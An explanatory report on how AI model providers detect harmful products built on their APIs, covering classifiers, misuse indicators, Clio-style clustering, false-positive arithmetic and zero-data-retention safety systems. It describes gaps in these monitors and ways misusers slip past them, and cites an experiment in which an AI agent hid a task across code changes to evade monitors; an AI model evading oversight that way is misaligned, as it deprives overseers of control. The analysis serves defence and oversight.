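Apple acknowledged that it had long prohibited both practices. Tsai, a software developer, argues that stronger wording will not help because App Review can only punish this kind of deception after it happens. Tsai is right about detection, but the threat of expulsion might discourage a developer who has other apps to lose. It would do less to discourage a network that releases dozens of apps a week, unless Apple can also stop its members from opening new accounts.

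Harsher penalties also make mistakes more harmful. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, on a developer whose account Apple terminated for misleading behaviour. According to Shoemaker, Apple's letter did not identify an app, a date or a screenshot, so the developer had to guess what to dispute.

Some of the harmful apps that the stores missed were not disguised. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nude images, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used to make deepfake nudes*. Another 16 refused only some of the attempts. Earlier in 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reported on "nudify" apps that the group's researchers had found simply by searching the stores. People had downloaded those apps 483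 million times, and 31 of them were rated suitable for minors. Apple and Google could have caught many of these apps by trying them with a few test photographs, though better reviewing might not have exposed the hidden network.

### Changes after approval

A product built on an API is even easier to change than a phone app. The toy maker can edit the system prompt on its server and change how all eight thousand bears behave within hours. It may do this with good intentions, perhaps because children found the bear dull, and never learn that the edit also made the bear more likely to talk about knives. Moving to a newer model could have a similar effect, even if the instructions stay the same.

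Connections to outside services create the same problem. The operator of such a service can change what it sends to the chatbot while the chatbot's listing and instructions stay the same. Shen and colleagues found that GPTs with these connections answered inappropriate questions more often than misused GPTs without tools, by an average of 22.81% in the illegal activity category.

Reviewing every change would be slow and penalise integrators who fix faults quickly. A provider could instead require a new review when an integrator adds a major feature, starts serving children or requests a riskier capability. This would rely on integrators to report those changes, which dishonest ones wouldn't do.

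A model provider can detect changes to an approved product more easily than Apple could. Apple approved apps that later loaded different content from the developers' own website, whereas an integrator's system prompt normally passes through the provider's computers with every request. If the provider kept the prompt it approved, software could compare it with the current one and alert a reviewer when the product had changed substantially. This would work best on careless integrators, because a fraudster could leave the approved product running and send the harmful requests from another account.

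## Monitoring traffic for signs of a harmful product

After launch, a provider learns about a product mainly from its traffic. There is far too much of it for people to read, so classifiers score each request. The provider then adds up the scores for each account and compares accounts, and human investigators look into the few that stand out.

### From a single request to an investigation

Suppose a child asks the bear how to light a match. The provider can run both the question and the bear's answer through classifiers. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud, describes classifiers that detect harmful text and images in prompts and answers and assign each a severity level. The match question would probably get a low severity level, since adults often ask it.

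Providers can learn little about a product from a single score, so they next look at the account. Microsoft scores each customer's pattern of use, considering how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI first warns it and later cuts off its access. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, the company keeps metrics on customers who break its rules, and certain thresholds trigger automatic action or a review.

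The number of flagged requests can mislead if the provider ignores how many requests the account sends. If classifiers flag 30 of the toy maker's 20,000 daily requests, that is far less worrying than 30 flags among 200 requests. But a high rate doesn't prove that a product is harmful, because an honest content-moderation company would have one of the highest rates.

Some misuse becomes visible only when the provider compares accounts. Fifty accounts that each generate a modest amount of advertising copy look like fifty small businesses unless the provider notices that they all use nearly the same instructions and cover the same topic.

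People ultimately decide what the flags mean. Anthropic's reviewers handle borderline cases and check whether the classifiers are labelling content correctly. OpenAI described a similar division of work in 2023, and said it also investigated anomalies in API traffic to learn about new types of abuse. Investigating the most serious cases involves much more than reading flagged messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that its threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems for identifying dissidents and a network of fake dating apps that defrauded their users. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what its investigators typically find.

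### Known risks and unusual patterns

The provider first has to decide what the software should look for. Javadi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed a framework for this in 2020, when the main worry was services such as face recognition rather than chatbots.

The information available to a provider can be divided into four kinds. Metadata, such as a request's time, size and IP address, describes the request without revealing its content. Content is what the customer sends and what the service returns. Processing by-products are data the service generates while processing a request. In face recognition, these include face encodings, which are lists of numbers that represent a face so that software can compare it with others. Derived data is what the provider produces from the other three, such as a profile of a customer's normal use.

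The provider uses this information to build misuse indicators, which are criteria for deciding whether a customer deserves a closer look. It can write indicators in advance for risks it already knows about. Javadi and colleagues give five for face and object recognition. The last column of the table below gives an example of an innocent customer who might also meet each one.

| Indicator | Possible misuse | Innocent customer |
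|---|---|---|
| A high rate of face-detection requests | Surveillance of a population | A popular photo app |
| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of crowds | A school photographer |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | A photo-storage service |
| Many attempts to find a particular person | Tracking that person | A family searching its albums for a grandmother |
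| Objects on a watch list, such as placards | Screening of protests | A newspaper's picture archive |

The provider can measure the first indicator from metadata alone, which it probably already collects for billing. The third is harder to measure, because a thousand photographs could show anywhere from one person to a thousand. *Usage Pattern Monitoring for the misuse of 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, 2020) suggested grouping similar face encodings and counting the groups. A year later, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (Javadi, Norval and colleagues) reported that this showed promise for estimating how many different people's faces a customer was processing. The provider would not need to know anyone's name, though it would still be analysing their faces.

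Indicators can also be more informative together. A customer who looks for both placards and faces in the same images is more likely to be monitoring a protest than one who looks for either alone.

Indicators written in advance can't catch misuse that nobody foresaw, so the Cambridge framework also compares a customer's usage with its own past usage or with that of other customers. A company might warrant review if it suddenly uses face recognition far more than before, or if its pattern of use is unlike any other customer's. Javadi, Norval and colleagues grouped customers' usage patterns by similarity and found that this could reveal common types of behaviour and outliers.

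Both comparisons can miss harmful products. Comparing the toy maker with its own past could reveal a stolen key, because the account would start behaving differently. But a product that was harmful from its first day has no earlier, harmless traffic to compare against. Comparing customers with their peers works only if most of the peers behave well. It also casts suspicion on honest companies that are doing something new, and it may miss a romance scam that looks much like the many legitimate companion apps.

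Javadi listed the lack of real-world data as one of the challenges of this research. The Cambridge work therefore supports the idea that a provider could compute these indicators, but it can't be used to estimate how much misuse they would catch.

OpenAI's early experience shows why a provider needs both approaches. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company prepared for risks such as political disinformation, then found customers using GPT-3 for spam about dubious medical products and for role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study later found that the limits had little effect on policy violations.

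### Recognising a product from its traffic

With language models, the system prompt is usually the best clue to what the product is. It comes with the requests, so the provider can group traffic that shares a prompt and treat it as one product, which is useful when a customer has several. If the toy maker also runs a chatbot for shop owners, the provider can review what the bear is saying to children separately from complaints about late deliveries.

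Providers can also link accounts by comparing their prompts. Anthropic found a large group of accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play from Claude, and concluded that someone was coordinating them. The accounts were on its consumer chatbot, but the same comparison would work on API customers' system prompts.

Distinctive wording can identify software even after a model has summarised the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how testers at Imperial College London linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project with a high degree of confidence. They hadn't seen any of the conversations, but a short description of the group repeated some of the project's own phrasing. Anthropic wants to prevent this in data it publishes, but an investigator could use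 the same kind of clue to identify a product.

The volume and timing of traffic are weaker clues because they also depend on what a product is for. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people using its chat products asked for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. Tax-related conversations in the United States were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and personal use of the API followed a similar weekly pattern from a lower starting point.

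Requests from the bear should therefore peak after school, at weekends and on Christmas morning. If the account sends the same number of requests every minute through the night, the provider might suspect that they come from an automated program rather than from children. But the toy maker could also be testing a new version, or have sold many bears in a distant time zone, such as Australia's.

A mismatch between clues is often more informative than any single clue. For example, if an account's system prompt describes a friendly bear but its requests are for invoices in bulk, that would suggest someone else is using the account, even if no classifier flags the invoices.

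### Telling end users apart

Safety identifiers help a provider tell whether flagged requests stem from one user's misuse or a fault in the product. Suppose classifiers flag 60 of the bear's requests in one day. If 58 carry the same identifier, one end user is probably misusing the bear. If the 60 requests carry 55 different identifiers, the fault is more likely to be in the product.

OpenAI lets integrators send a session ID as the identifier for people who try a product without logging in. With these identifiers, OpenAI can tell the integrator which end user a problem is linked to and, if it is confident of a violation, block that user instead of the whole organisation.

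This gives honest integrators a reason to send identifiers, because otherwise one person's misuse could disrupt service for everyone else. Identifiers are optional, though, so many products may send none. They also do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs. If the bear talks through one API and makes pictures through another, the toy maker has to send the child's identifier to both, or OpenAI will be able to link only part of the child's activity to it.

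The integrator creates the identifiers, and OpenAI has no simple way to confirm that each one represents one person. Two sisters might share a toy bear, and someone OpenAI has blocked might open a new account with the integrator, though OpenAI asks integrators to prevent this. An integrator whose product is malicious by design has little reason to help. Identifiers are therefore most useful against people who misuse somebody else's legitimate product.

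### Summarising accounts and grouping conversations

A classifier reduces each request to a score, which leaves out most of what happened. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al.) gives the example of a customer who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The customer could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each click is harmless on its own, so adding up the scores for thousands of clicks would not reveal the fraud.

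Their method, which Anthropic introduced with Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024, keeps more of the meaning. A model first summarizes each request and answer in a few hundred tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), recording what the customer wanted and any real-world outcome. A model can then read several hundred summaries in a single prompt, usually all from one customer, and write a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular requests for a human reviewer to check.

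Anthropic has monitored API traffic with a system that summarizes single interactions and reports on whole accounts. Its staff compared summaries of single interactions with the original requests and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues found the account reports "highly reliable" in practice but gave no comparable score. The system also flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst real-world behaviour it had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

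Clio, another Anthropic system, looks across many customers at once. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model extracts facts from each conversation, such as its language and a short summary of its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and groups the ones that lie near each other.
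3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The groups go into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by language, growth or safety score.

For ordinary research, Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that contains private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, so cost is not much of an obstacle to wide use.

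Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about concerning subjects, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed the fall partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid engaging with the material, which may also have made the artificial conversations worse. Both figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, so a provider would need a different test to learn how many harmful customers Clio finds.

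In one real case, Clio identified a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinating abuse and removed them. Another investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. Clio also grouped together some activity in formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

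When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops some of the privacy protections by keeping small groups of conversations and allowing results to be traced back to accounts. It limits access to a few authorised staff. Anthropic also runs Clio on a subset of first-party API traffic, meaning requests that customers send directly to Anthropic rather than through a cloud platform. It excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. The results in the 2024 paper, however, all come from the consumer chatbot.

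Anthropic has since shown that this kind of analysis is practical for API traffic on a large scale. In September 2025, it published an economic study of a large fraction of its first-party API traffic, and its June 2026 report included such traffic again. These studies examined the work customers were doing, so they do not measure how many harmful products Anthropic could find the same way.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). When an ordinary research run turns up violations, Anthropic gives the grouped data to its Safeguards team. The accompanying guidance warns that descriptions can "assume the worst" and overstate problems. If an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, the model will report a problem in every one. An alarming group title is therefore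 a reason to investigate. Tamkin and colleagues said Anthropic did not punish anyone automatically based on Clio's groups alone.

Other researchers have built on the idea with stronger privacy protection, because summaries can reveal private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explores this risk. *Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) pursues the same goal and compares its approach with a Urania-style method. A provider could use such tools to learn that romance scams were becoming more common, but it would need another method to find the account behind a particular scam, because differential privacy hides individual contributions.

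### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful products are rare. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a provider has 500,000 API customers and 0.1% of them, or 500, run harmful products. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers would produce 450 correct flags and 4,995 false ones.

The detector flags 450 of the 500 harmful customers, or 90%, and 4,995 of the 499,500 innocent ones, or 1%. Only about 8% of the 5,445 flagged customers are therefore harmful. If the provider suspended everyone on the list, it would cut off about 11 innocent customers for each harmful one.

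Now suppose the provider adds a second stage, such as a closer examination of each flagged account, which keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first stage's, the results are:

| | Harmful customers | Innocent customers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 500 | 499,500 | |
| Flagged by the first stage | 450 | 4,995 | 8% |
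| Still flagged after the second | 405 | about 250 | 62% |

The second stage makes the workload manageable. If a person takes an hour to investigate each customer, one person working full time would need about three years for the first list and about four months for the second. But the provider then misses 95 of the 500 harmful customers instead of 50. Even the shorter list includes about 250 innocent customers, so a person should review each case before the provider shuts down someone's business.

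The result depends heavily on how common harmful products are. If 1% of customers were harmful instead of 0.1%, nearly half of the first detector's flags would be correct. The result depends just as much on the false positive rate, which the Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* warns is often 20–40% in anomaly detection. If that means 20% of innocent customers are flagged, the provider in this example would have 99,900 false flags, and fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

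The 62% is also optimistic, because real stages are rarely independent. They often work from the same text and make the same mistakes. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, they found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, questions about computer security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. On a consumer chatbot, such mistakes are spread over many people, but a company that sells a CV-writing tool might send thousands of CV requests a day through the API. Adding up the scores would then make the mistake look like a pattern of abuse, and a second model that also tended to flag personal details would confirm it.

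If the second stage kept half of the false flags instead of 5%, only about 14% of the remaining flags would be correct. Human reviewers may not catch the false ones, because a reviewer who starts with a label such as "likely fraud" may read ambiguous messages as fraud. Sumers and colleagues had reviewers read a random sample of the customer's requests as well as those the summary cited, which gives them a chance to notice that the summary is wrong.

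The best second stage uses different information from the first. For the CV tool, an investigator could visit the company's website, try the product or ask the customer to explain it. These checks are slower than running another model, but they are much less likely to repeat the classifier's mistake.

### Harm spread over many requests

Customers may also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The click farm does this without trying, because its work consists of small, ordinary actions. Other customers do it deliberately to avoid alerting the model or the provider.

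*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests 17 versions of a monitor, including models that read only the latest message and models that read the whole conversation. The benchmark includes 582 conversations in which a user breaks a harmful goal into three to thirteen smaller requests to an AI agent, and 583 harmless conversations for comparison.

Given one harmful and one harmless conversation, the monitors that judged the agent's actions would score the harmful one higher about 95% of the time. Pramod and colleagues then tested whether the first alarm came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had achieved the overall goal. An earlier alarm interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong, and a later one can't prevent the harm, such as the agent sending data to a thief. All the monitors did poorly on this test.

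Timing matters less for a harmful product than for a single theft. If a romance scam runs for months, an alarm in the third week is too late for the first victims but can still protect later ones. The 95% is probably too optimistic, though. A language model generated the agents' replies and the results of their actions, and Pramod and colleagues expect real adversaries to be more inventive than their benchmark. Half of these conversations were harmful, whereas misuse is rare in real traffic. Pramod and colleagues also judged monitors at settings that flagged up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would give the investigators in the example above far more alerts than they could handle.

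The monitors in the benchmark also had the advantage of seeing the whole task in one conversation. An integrator's requests may arrive in thousands of separate conversations, linked only by the API key. Some may go to another provider, so neither provider sees them all. If the integrator has zero data retention, the provider may not have last week's requests to compare with today's.

Giving a monitor more history is not always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and others in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that only received more of the earlier changes missed it, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. Anthropic's account summaries are similar in that they record what each request was for, not only whether it looked harmful.

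### Careless products that look normal

A careless developer can be even harder to detect than a deceptive one. Suppose a toy bear built on a provider's model tells a six-year-old where people usually keep matches, agrees to keep a secret from her mother and encourages her to go on talking after bedtime. Each answer might be acceptable in a conversation with an adult. The toy maker isn't hiding anything, the traffic peaks after school as expected, and no other account is involved.

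A general-purpose classifier is unlikely to flag any of this, because the harm comes from who is listening. OpenAI's guidance on its GPT-5 checks currently lists only risky biological or chemical activity as grounds for blocking an end user's identifier. That priority may be sensible for preventing catastrophes, but it would not help with the bear. Classifiers can also miss content that clearly breaks the rules. Anthropic's classifiers flagged only 31% of the chatbot conversations that Clio grouped under unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

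Comparing the toy maker with other makers of talking toys might not help either, because their toys could have the same fault. Any resulting accident would not appear in the traffic.

A provider could detect more harmful products, with fewer false alarms, by first using system prompts to find products for children and then judging their conversations by a stricter standard. Suppose 2,000 of the 500,000 customers make products for children and 100 of those products are unsafe. If the stricter detector also caught 90% of unsafe products and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce 90 true flags and 19 false ones, so about 83% of its flags would be correct. The method would miss any product whose system prompt didn't mention children, and a toy maker that carelessly skipped testing might well have omitted that detail.

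## Privacy costs and monitoring without reading customer data

To detect harm spread over many requests, a provider usually has to store the requests long enough to compare them. This may not matter to the maker of a spelling app, but a hospital's requests may contain diagnoses, and a law firm's may contain what clients told their lawyers in confidence. These customers may be unable to let the provider store such text for a month or let its staff read it.

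Customers may resist data retention even where the law allows it. OpenAI lets healthcare customers who have signed a special agreement send it patients' information under some settings that retain data, so US health-privacy rules don't forbid retention altogether. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies also objected to the work involved, because they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts if they let another supplier store their data. Some also have strict rules about who may see material such as drug-safety reports, and wanted their own trained staff to do any reviewing.

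### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI can keep abuse monitoring logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Its documentation now lists five alternatives:

| Setting | What happens to prompts and answers | Review by OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Default | They go into the logs for up to 30 days | Possible |
| Modified abuse monitoring | They stay out of the logs, but features that need stored data can still store it | Not through the logs, apart from rare image and file cases |
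| Zero data retention (ZDR) | They stay out of the logs, and OpenAI also turns off stored responses on its main endpoints | None, apart from suspected child abuse images |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Selected records go to storage that the customer controls | None, with the same exception |
| Private Retention | They go into encrypted logs on OpenAI's computers | Only if the law requires it, with the same exception |
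| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep whatever its classifiers flag | Possible for flagged content |

A customer has to apply for modified abuse monitoring or ZDR through OpenAI's sales team and accept extra requirements. It also becomes responsible for making sure its end users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's documentation does not list the approval criteria, so it's hard to tell whether a small toy maker would qualify.

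After giving written notice, OpenAI can impose the last two settings on a customer it has already approved by making particular models ineligible for that customer's ZDR or modified monitoring. For Safety Retention, it must also have a reasonable need to investigate or prevent severely risky activity.

Some customers may want these settings for reasons other than secrecy. For example, an integrator that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must have one of the five alternatives. Other customers may find ZDR restrictive, because it is not available for some features that depend on stored data, such as uploaded files and large batches of requests.

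Under zero data retention (ZDR), classifiers can still score each request while the model answers it, but OpenAI keeps no text to compare with later requests.

Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags for human review. Customers cannot opt out of this exception, because US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material. The exception covers only images, so it would not preserve a text conversation in which a product tries to groom a child.

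### How the rules changed in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for anyone using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* described the rule as mandatory on all traffic and noted that it overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. The override applied only to the new models, so a bank with such an agreement could keep using older Claude models without retention, or turn on retention in a separate workspace and use Fable 5 there.

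Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only when classifiers can look across many requests. Anthropic staff can't read the stored text by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after an automated system flags it, and the system records each access in a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

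OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI's existing safeguards for zero data retention examined each interaction separately. The new system would look for patterns across several interactions without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

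Anthropic softened its rule on 1 September. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that would let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the system would protect customers as well as zero data retention does while still letting the company act against malicious use.

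OpenAI's system reached customers first. OpenAI began rolling it out to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by Convective, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI. OpenAI's documentation now includes the system among its retention settings and refers to a technical white paper on it.

Anthropic's system was not yet available in October, when the company's *Cyber Verification Program* described what customers could do once it was. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists Fable 5.2 as designated on 9 November, says the system "will roll out in phases". In the meantime, Anthropic has extended the temporary ZDR offer to Fable 5.2.

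Under that offer, eligible customers may use ZDR with the Fable models only for their own internal business applications. A bank could use ZDR for a tool that helps its analysts read contracts, but the toy maker could not use it for a bear that talks to the public. The companies behind some products built on Claude can offer ZDR to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

This restriction makes the temporary offer less risky, since most harmful integrations have outside users. But it covers only the Fable models, and a romance scammer doesn't need one to write affectionate messages. If the scammer could get ZDR on an older model, Anthropic's June rule would not affect the scam.

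Anthropic gives approved security professionals versions of its models with fewer blocks, and normally requires data retention and human review of automated flags in return. Under the temporary arrangement, organisations that already have ZDR on Fable or Mythos can use this programme without retention. Anthropic is therefore accepting, for some selected customers, a monitoring gap that it said in June was too risky for models of this class. Vetting these customers reduces the risk, but would not help if someone stole their credentials.

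### Where the records go and who sees the alerts

If a hospital uses an OpenAI model under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, most requests leave no stored copy. When a classifier refers an interaction for closer examination, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to storage that the hospital controls on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.

Convective, drawing on OpenAI's guide to the system, explains that these records expire after 30 days and that the hospital must not set its storage to delete them earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy of the record itself. If the hospital also manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the record.

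Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the hospital receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The hospital can look up the conversations and investigate. OpenAI cannot open them itself, but the hospital can send it some of them to appeal or to explain what its staff were doing.

Anthropic's design similarly keeps activity data in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and theft of the customer's credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

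| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | The customer's storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud | The customer's storage on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, if it chooses this |
| What the system reviews | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | A rolling window of traffic |
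| Who holds the keys | OpenAI holds one, and the customer can add its own | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | The flag |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who reads the text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated review |

Customers must opt in to each part of Anthropic's system separately. A company could store the records itself but keep Anthropic's human review, which would leave Anthropic with much the same ability to investigate as it has now. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic charges nothing for the system, although customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

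OpenAI also has a version for customers whose text it stores on its own computers. Its August preview described encrypting that text with keys that only the customer holds, so OpenAI would be unable to read it. The Private Retention setting in its current documentation promises encryption and no human review unless the law requires it. This is a weaker promise if OpenAI holds the keys, because the customer then has to trust OpenAI's rules about access.

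Storing only some interactions protects privacy but limits what the monitor can find. Suppose the sampling rule selects one request in 100. A romance scam operation that sent 5,000 unflagged messages in a month would leave about 50 records, which might be enough to show a pattern. A smaller operation that sent 60 would more likely than not leave none.

Misuse by several customers together is a harder problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention coordination across accounts as a reason for monitoring over time. If fifty apparently separate companies send similar advertising spam, someone has to compare their records, but each company's records would now be in its own storage account under its own keys. Neither announcement explains how the monitor would compare them. OpenAI's index might help if it contained enough information to link the accounts, though a more detailed index would also reveal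 more about honest customers.

### How a monitor can read encrypted text

Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but software has to decrypt the file before analysing it. If a provider's software does this on the provider's computers, customers have to trust that staff can't read the decrypted text.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on scrambled data, so in principle a provider could use it to monitor customers without decrypting their data. In practice it is far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a system for running language models confidentially, cites one that uses this encryption and generates only about 0.2 tokens a second. At that speed, a 100-token report on a suspicious customer would take more than eight minutes, not counting the time to read the records. Another technique the paper describes requires developers to retrain the model first.

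*OpenPcc* favours trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor. The text is readable inside the sealed area, but the computer's operator should not be able to see it. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which software it is running, a process called remote attestation. A hospital could check this statement before releasing its key, to confirm that the software was the agreed monitor and not a version that also copied patient records.

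OpenAI did not say in its August announcement whether Private Safety Processing would work this way, but Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads the company's work on private infrastructure, has discussed the same techniques in public. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy because outsiders can audit them.

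Tetali also lists software updates, appeals and security incidents among the unsolved difficulties. A provider needs to update its monitor when it discovers a new type of scam, but customers are then trusting a different version from the one they checked. If they insist on inspecting every update, the monitor will lag behind new scams, but if they accept updates automatically, their original check gives them much less assurance.

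Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the basic idea is sound, since security companies have long worked from derived signals instead of full records. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Gogia said the hard part was verification. A system that detects behaviour over time has to retain some information, so customers need to know what it retains. Gogia also pointed out that zero retention moves the burden of investigation from the provider to the customer.

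### When the integrator is the wrongdoer

Both designs work best when the customer is honest. If a thief steals the hospital's API key, or an employee uses the hospital's account to plan a cyberattack, the hospital wants to know. It can also see who was on shift and ask them what they were doing, which a reviewer at Anthropic could not. An integrator likewise wants to know when an end user is misusing its product, and is well placed to investigate.

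Suppose instead that the customer is a company running a romance scam. If the monitor detected a pattern of fraud and sent the evidence to the customer, it would warn the scammer, who could close the alert. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. The design suits companies like these because they are much more likely to be victims of misuse than to have built a fraudulent product.

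OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal, which it says it can use to decide whether to take action. It would know, for instance, that a scammer's account had produced a severe alert for fraud, and could suspend the account without reading any messages.

It is less clear whether Anthropic could do the same. Its announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". It doesn't say that Anthropic receives a copy or a summary. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, said the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic's software would therefore generate the flags, and Anthropic could presumably arrange to receive them, but the announcement doesn't commit it to doing so.

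Anthropic says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic from customers on the temporary ZDR arrangement, and that it may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. It can also suspend customers under its contracts. It can therefore act on a single request that a real-time classifier catches. The documents don't show that it can act on a pattern found by Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, although such patterns were its reason for requiring retention.

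A signal that contains only a category and severity gives OpenAI enough to suspend a customer, but not enough to be sure the suspension is correct. Customers with ZDR have already passed an approval process, so harmful products are probably rarer among them, which would make a larger share of flags false. Suppose there are 50,000 such customers and 10 of them run harmful products. The two-stage detector from the earlier example, which flags 81% of harmful customers and 0.05% of innocent ones, would flag about 8 harmful customers and 25 innocent ones. If OpenAI suspended all 33, about three-quarters of the suspensions would be mistakes.

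With ordinary logs, a person could read the conversations and clear most of the 25. Under Private Safety Processing, that person has to ask the customers to share them. An honest toy maker would probably agree, but an honest law firm might have to refuse because the conversations belong to its clients' cases, so its refusal would look the same as a scammer's. A dishonest customer could also share only the conversations that made it look innocent, though OpenAI's index might show that some were missing.

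OpenAI can still examine the product from outside without breaking its promise about stored text. If the public can use the product, this may reveal more than the logs. OpenAI would learn little this way about an internal tool or a scam that contacts its victims privately.

If OpenAI remained suspicious, it could move the customer to Safety Retention and have its staff read flagged conversations from then on. This is the only setting that would let an investigator see a reluctant customer's messages. But OpenAI has to notify the customer first, so a scammer could leave or behave better, and the setting can't recover conversations that OpenAI never kept.

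The customer also holds the evidence. OpenAI requires customers to keep Private Safety Processing records for 30 days. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic's customers will store their records under their own retention policies, which leaves open whether Anthropic will set a minimum period. A provider could withdraw access when records are missing. That would give dishonest customers a reason to keep their records, but it would not recover the missing ones.

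The best protection is therefore to decide carefully who gets these settings. A provider could offer them to hospitals, banks and other organisations that have shown they need them, and keep ordinary logs for new companies whose products it knows little about. Anthropic's restriction to internal applications follows this logic. This approach would be unfair to some small companies that handle sensitive data. A therapy start-up, for example, may need privacy as much as a hospital does but has a much shorter record to show the provider.

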